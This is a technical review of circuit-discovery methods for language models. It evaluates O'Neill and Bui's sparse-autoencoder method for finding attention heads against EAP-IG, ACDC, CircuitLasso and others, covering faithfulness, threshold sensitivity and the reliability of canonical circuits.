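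Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested methods on four tasks in four language models. They measured how closely circuits of many sizes reproduce the full model's behaviour, rather than comparing them with canonical circuits. On their main distance measure, where zero is perfect, EAP and EAP-IG both scored 0.03 for IOI on GPT-2 Small, while information flow routes scored 0.42 and random circuits 0.75. The gradient averaging made a clear difference on a small Qwen model, where EAP scored 0.15 and EAP-IG 0.02. Across all the tests, the version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs did best.

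Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so that they could compute an AUC for how well each method finds the true edges without relying on a circuit mapped by hand. The version of EAP-IG that had best reproduced behaviour scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP at 0.73. Another version of EAP-IG, which averages over internal activations, scored highest at 0.81.

Since then, researchers have mostly improved on EAP-IG by combining it with other techniques. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on MIB. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants and edge pruning. Another recomputed EAP-IG scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign. Both generally matched or beat the earlier methods. Seth and colleagues recommend plain EAP-IG as the default, and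 someone with more compute might add edge pruning.

O'Neill and Bui's method is not in the MIB results or among the thirteen discovery methods in *CircuitKIT*. It would probably start at a disadvantage on MIB, because a circuit that includes a head is counted as including all of that head's outgoing connections. When Mueller and colleagues applied attribution patching to whole components instead of edges, the distance for IOI on GPT-2 Small rose from 0.03 to 0.38.

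## How far can the circuits it returns be trusted?

AUC summarizes a method's accuracy over all thresholds, but extracting a circuit requires choosing a single threshold. O'Neill and Bui chose the one with the best F1 score, which balances precision (the share of chosen heads that are canonical) against recall (the share of canonical heads that are chosen). This gave 40 heads for IOI, where the canonical circuit has 26, and 29 heads for greater-than, where it has nine. Even if the chosen heads included every canonical head, precision would be 65% (26/40) on IOI and 31% (9/29) on greater-than. Choosing heads at random would give an average precision of 18% on IOI and 6% on greater-than.

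A user with a new task might do worse, because computing an F1 score requires the answer key.

### Do the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour?

O'Neill and Bui also tested whether the chosen heads are enough to do the task. They replaced the output of every head outside the chosen set with its output on a corrupted prompt. For IOI, the corrupted prompt swaps the repeated name, so "Mary gave" becomes "John gave" and the right answer changes from "John" to "Mary". With all 144 heads corrupted, the model's output favors the wrong name as strongly as it normally favors the right one. For greater-than, the corrupted start year ends in 01.

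Faithfulness places a circuit's score on a scale from the fully corrupted model (0) to the full model (1). The formula comes from an early version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). For the IOI circuit it gives

(3.62 − (−3.55)) / (3.55 − (−3.55)) = 7.17 / 7.10 = 1.01

| Heads left intact | IOI logit difference | IOI faithfulness | Greater-than probability difference | Greater-than faithfulness |
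|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 3.55 | 1.00 | 76.96% | 1.00 |
| SAE method's circuit (40 and 29 heads) | 3.62 | 1.01 | 76.54% | 1.00 |
| Canonical circuit (26 and 9 heads) | 4.11 | 1.08 | 71.30% | 0.95 |
| Random heads (40 and 29) | −2.23 | 0.19 | −37.91% | 0.02 |
| None | −3.55 | 0.00 | −40.32% | 0.00 |

The chosen heads provide most of what the model needs from its attention layers. The label "random complement" suggests that the random sets came only from heads outside the circuit, which would make them a weak comparison. But O'Neill and Bui also added heads in order of score and measured faithfulness at each size. Their circuits quickly approached the full model's performance as heads were added, and did at least as well as circuits from EAP at every threshold.

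A faithfulness score above 1 is no better than exactly 1, because the aim is to match the model. A circuit can exceed 1 by leaving out heads that normally lower the score. Faithfulness also tends to rise as a circuit grows, and reaches exactly 1 when the circuit includes every head. On greater-than, the nine canonical heads already score 0.95, so the SAE method's 20 or more extra heads add very little to the score.

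The test also leaves every MLP running. In the greater-than task, the late MLPs produce much of the model's preference for larger numbers, so the result shows only that the 29 heads give the MLPs the information they need. Besides faithfulness, Marks and colleagues test completeness by removing the circuit and checking whether the model can still do the task. O'Neill and Bui don't report that test, so the heads they left out might also be able to do part of the task.

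Average scores can hide large differences on individual prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* examines the prompts that GPT-2 Small gets wrong, just under 1% of its IOI prompts. The canonical circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right. But it repeated only 15.2% of the model's errors and chose the right name on the rest. Circuits from edge pruning had a faithfulness of 1.486 and repeated 11.4% of the errors. O'Neill and Bui report only averages, so their circuits could have the same problem.

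### Does finding negative name movers show that the method works?

The 40 IOI heads include both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head, counting from zero). Unlike ACDC with logit difference, the SAE method uses only the variation in a head's output, so a head that lowers the logit of whichever name it attends to should produce many codes, just like one that raises it.

A random set of 40 of the model's 144 heads would include both negative name movers about 8% of the time (40/144 × 39/143), so finding them is only modest evidence on its own. ACDC also finds both heads at a low threshold, so a fairer test would compare the two methods at the same circuit size. The SAE method also can't distinguish a negative name mover from an ordinary one, so O'Neill and Bui could label the two heads only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what they do.

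O'Neill and Bui also count it as an advantage that their circuit includes head 2.2, a previous-token head. But elsewhere in the paper they say they would expect such heads to behave identically on positive and negative prompts. If so, it is unclear why this head scored highly.

The docstring result is more encouraging because two very different methods agreed. The sparse-autoencoder method left out heads 0.2 and 0.4, the two that the ACDC team had judged irrelevant, even though the reference circuit includes them.

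### How much do the results depend on the settings?

O'Neill and Bui describe their method as robust, and it is largely robust to changes in the SAE's settings. They varied the number of features from 128 to 2,048 and the sparsity penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. AUC barely changed on IOI and docstring completion, and fell slightly on the greater-than task as both settings rose.

The choice of prompts matters more, as the greater-than results with different negative prompts showed. The greater-than task also needs far more prompts for counting than the other two, perhaps because there are about a hundred possible two-digit years. On both GPT-2 tasks, training the SAE on more data makes the circuit worse. Most users would expect it to help, and they couldn't detect the problem without a known correct circuit to compare against.

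The threshold is even harder to set, because the best value can differ greatly between tasks. It is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for IOI and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for greater-than, but about 1 × 10⁻⁷ for docstring completion, roughly a hundred million times larger. O'Neill and Bui suggest that one threshold might work for any task, which fits the first two values but not the third.

The right threshold also depends on the number of prompts, because the softmax acts on raw counts. Suppose the top head has 60 unique codes and another has 30. The second head scores roughly e⁻³⁰, or 10⁻¹³, and passes the IOI threshold. If extra prompts raised the counts to 90 and 45, its score would fall to about e⁻⁴⁵, or 3 × 10⁻²⁰, and the method would drop it, although it would still have half as many codes as the top head.

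With only ten positive prompts, however, the IOI threshold would keep all 144 heads. A head can't have more unique codes than there are positive prompts, so even a head with no unique codes would score at least 3 × 10⁻⁷. Ten prompts of each kind may be enough to rank the heads on IOI, but a user would need a new threshold to turn that ranking into a circuit.

### Does a difference in output show that a head matters?

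The most serious objection is that a high score shows that a head behaves differently on the two sets of prompts, but not that the model's answer depends on that difference. The method can therefore make two kinds of mistake.

The method can miss heads that are needed for the task but work the same way on both sets of prompts. In IOI, both sets contain names, so a head that only detects names might produce the same codes for both. O'Neill and Bui foresaw this problem and added random internet text to the SAE's training data, hoping that such heads would stand out, but this made the results on IOI worse.

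The method can also include heads that don't contribute to the task. Once an early head has written something task-related into the residual stream, any later head that reads it may produce a different output, whether or not the model uses that output. This may explain why the greater-than circuit includes several heads from layers 10 and 11 that are not in the canonical circuit. O'Neill and Bui suggest that these heads might only appear to do work that the MLPs do, but they leave open whether the heads contribute anything.

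Other methods that only observe a model have the same problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activation from a weighted sum of earlier components' activations. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining ones form the circuit. When Yin and colleagues applied it to SAE features in GPT-2 Small, one link joined a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". They call this link spurious and think it probably arose because the two often occur in the same sentences. They warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects.

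Even so, CircuitLasso shows that observation can work well. Yin and colleagues tested it on 17 small transformers with known circuits, counting how many edges each method got wrong. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors and took 16.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.98 errors and 49.1 seconds for EAP-IG. It may have an advantage over the SAE method because it analyzes many earlier components together. If two components vary together only because a third drives both, including the third can remove the false link. The SAE method's basic version scores each head separately, so it can't make this correction.

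The SAE method could serve as a first filter, with patching used to test the heads it returns. Testing 40 heads one by one takes 40 patching runs, far fewer than testing over 30,000 edges would take. Patching would help remove heads that don't contribute to the behavior, though backup heads can make an important head look unnecessary when it is patched alone. It wouldn't recover heads that the filter missed, and it would require choosing a metric, which O'Neill and Bui set out to avoid.

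### What happens without an answer key?

O'Neill and Bui tried such a case with induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence, where the model should predict "B" after "A B … A". The positive prompts were ten random tokens followed by the same ten, and the negative prompts followed the first ten with ten different tokens. They used a small transformer with two layers of eight heads each. They set the output of every head outside the circuit to zero and measured the KL divergence from the full model.

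As the circuits grew, the divergence fell about as fast for the edge-level version of the SAE method as for ACDC. This is a good result because, unlike ACDC, the SAE method doesn't select edges to keep the divergence low.

The node-level result is weaker. The divergence came close to zero only when the circuit included 12 to 15 of the model's 16 heads. A circuit that large does little to show which heads matter, though O'Neill and Bui take the result as a sign that the method avoids unimportant ones. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the same task, it found the two induction heads and the previous-token head that earlier researchers had identified. However, near-zero divergence is a strict target, and those three heads might not meet it either.

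O'Neill and Bui also ran the induction test on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and OPT-125M, which have 144 heads each. As they added heads to the circuit, performance recovered at a similar rate in all three models. This suggests the method isn't limited to GPT-2, at least on this task.

### Are the canonical circuits a sound answer key?

Some of the extra heads that the SAE method adds may belong in the circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* looked for heads that would make the canonical IOI circuit repeat more of GPT-2 Small's errors. It made 63 additions, each restoring a head at a particular token position. On new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit repeated rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on prompts that the model got right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same structure, the circuit typically repeated 29.3% of the errors. The canonical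 circuit therefore leaves out parts that affect the model's answers, but nobody has shown that these are the parts that the SAE method adds.

It is also doubtful that a task has a single correct circuit. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC 75 times on the copying task, with prompts made from rarer or more common words. In the largest model, two circuits found with equally common words shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges. Yet the circuits seemed to do the same computation. Adding the edges found only for one group of words to the edges common to all groups improved accuracy almost as much on the other groups as on that one. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

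If several circuits can describe a task equally well, a method scores lower whenever it finds a different one from the reference circuit researchers identified. This affects edge scores most directly. Two circuits with different edges can still use the same heads, so the SAE method's extra heads need a separate explanation.

### Are attention heads the right parts to look for?

A list of heads leaves out the MLPs and the positions at which each head acts, and position can be decisive. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports an experiment in which the researchers changed the keys that the name movers use to find names. Changing them at the position of the correct name reproduced 35 of 137 errors, while changing them only at other positions reproduced none.

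O'Neill and Bui plotted the most common positive code for three IOI heads and found that it was more active on positive prompts than on negative ones. This links the code to the task but doesn't explain what information it represents.

Marks and colleagues instead make the SAE features themselves the parts of the circuit. They estimate each feature's effect on the answer with gradients and keep the features with the largest effects. They also include the SAE's reconstruction errors as parts, to account for what the features miss. On subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are", for example), about 100 parts explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, whereas explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 parts and 50,000 neurons. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret than neurons. But removing the reconstruction errors from the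 residual stream badly disrupted the model, so the features alone don't give a full explanation.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether SAEs are needed. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Measuring neurons inside the MLP, before its final layer mixes them together, gave circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring the MLP's output. When they also used a better gradient method, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which matched SAE features without training an SAE.

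Arora and colleagues also tested what individual neurons do. They asked Llama 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and changed the strength of one neuron that seemed to promote capital cities. In most cases they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. O'Neill and Bui didn't run this kind of experiment on the heads they selected, so their evidence for the role of any single head is weaker.

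### Can other researchers check the results?

O'Neill and Bui's paper is a preprint marked "under review", and they promise to release code on acceptance. Anyone rebuilding the method from the text alone would find inconsistencies. The sparsity penalty is 0.02 in the main text but "typically about 0.01" in the appendix. The edge-level version keeps half of the head pairs according to the main text, but a quarter according to the caption of the main results table. The logit difference for random IOI heads is −2.23 in the tables and −1.97 in the appendix text. These differences are too small to overturn the main results, but the edge-level scores might change with the number of pairs kept.
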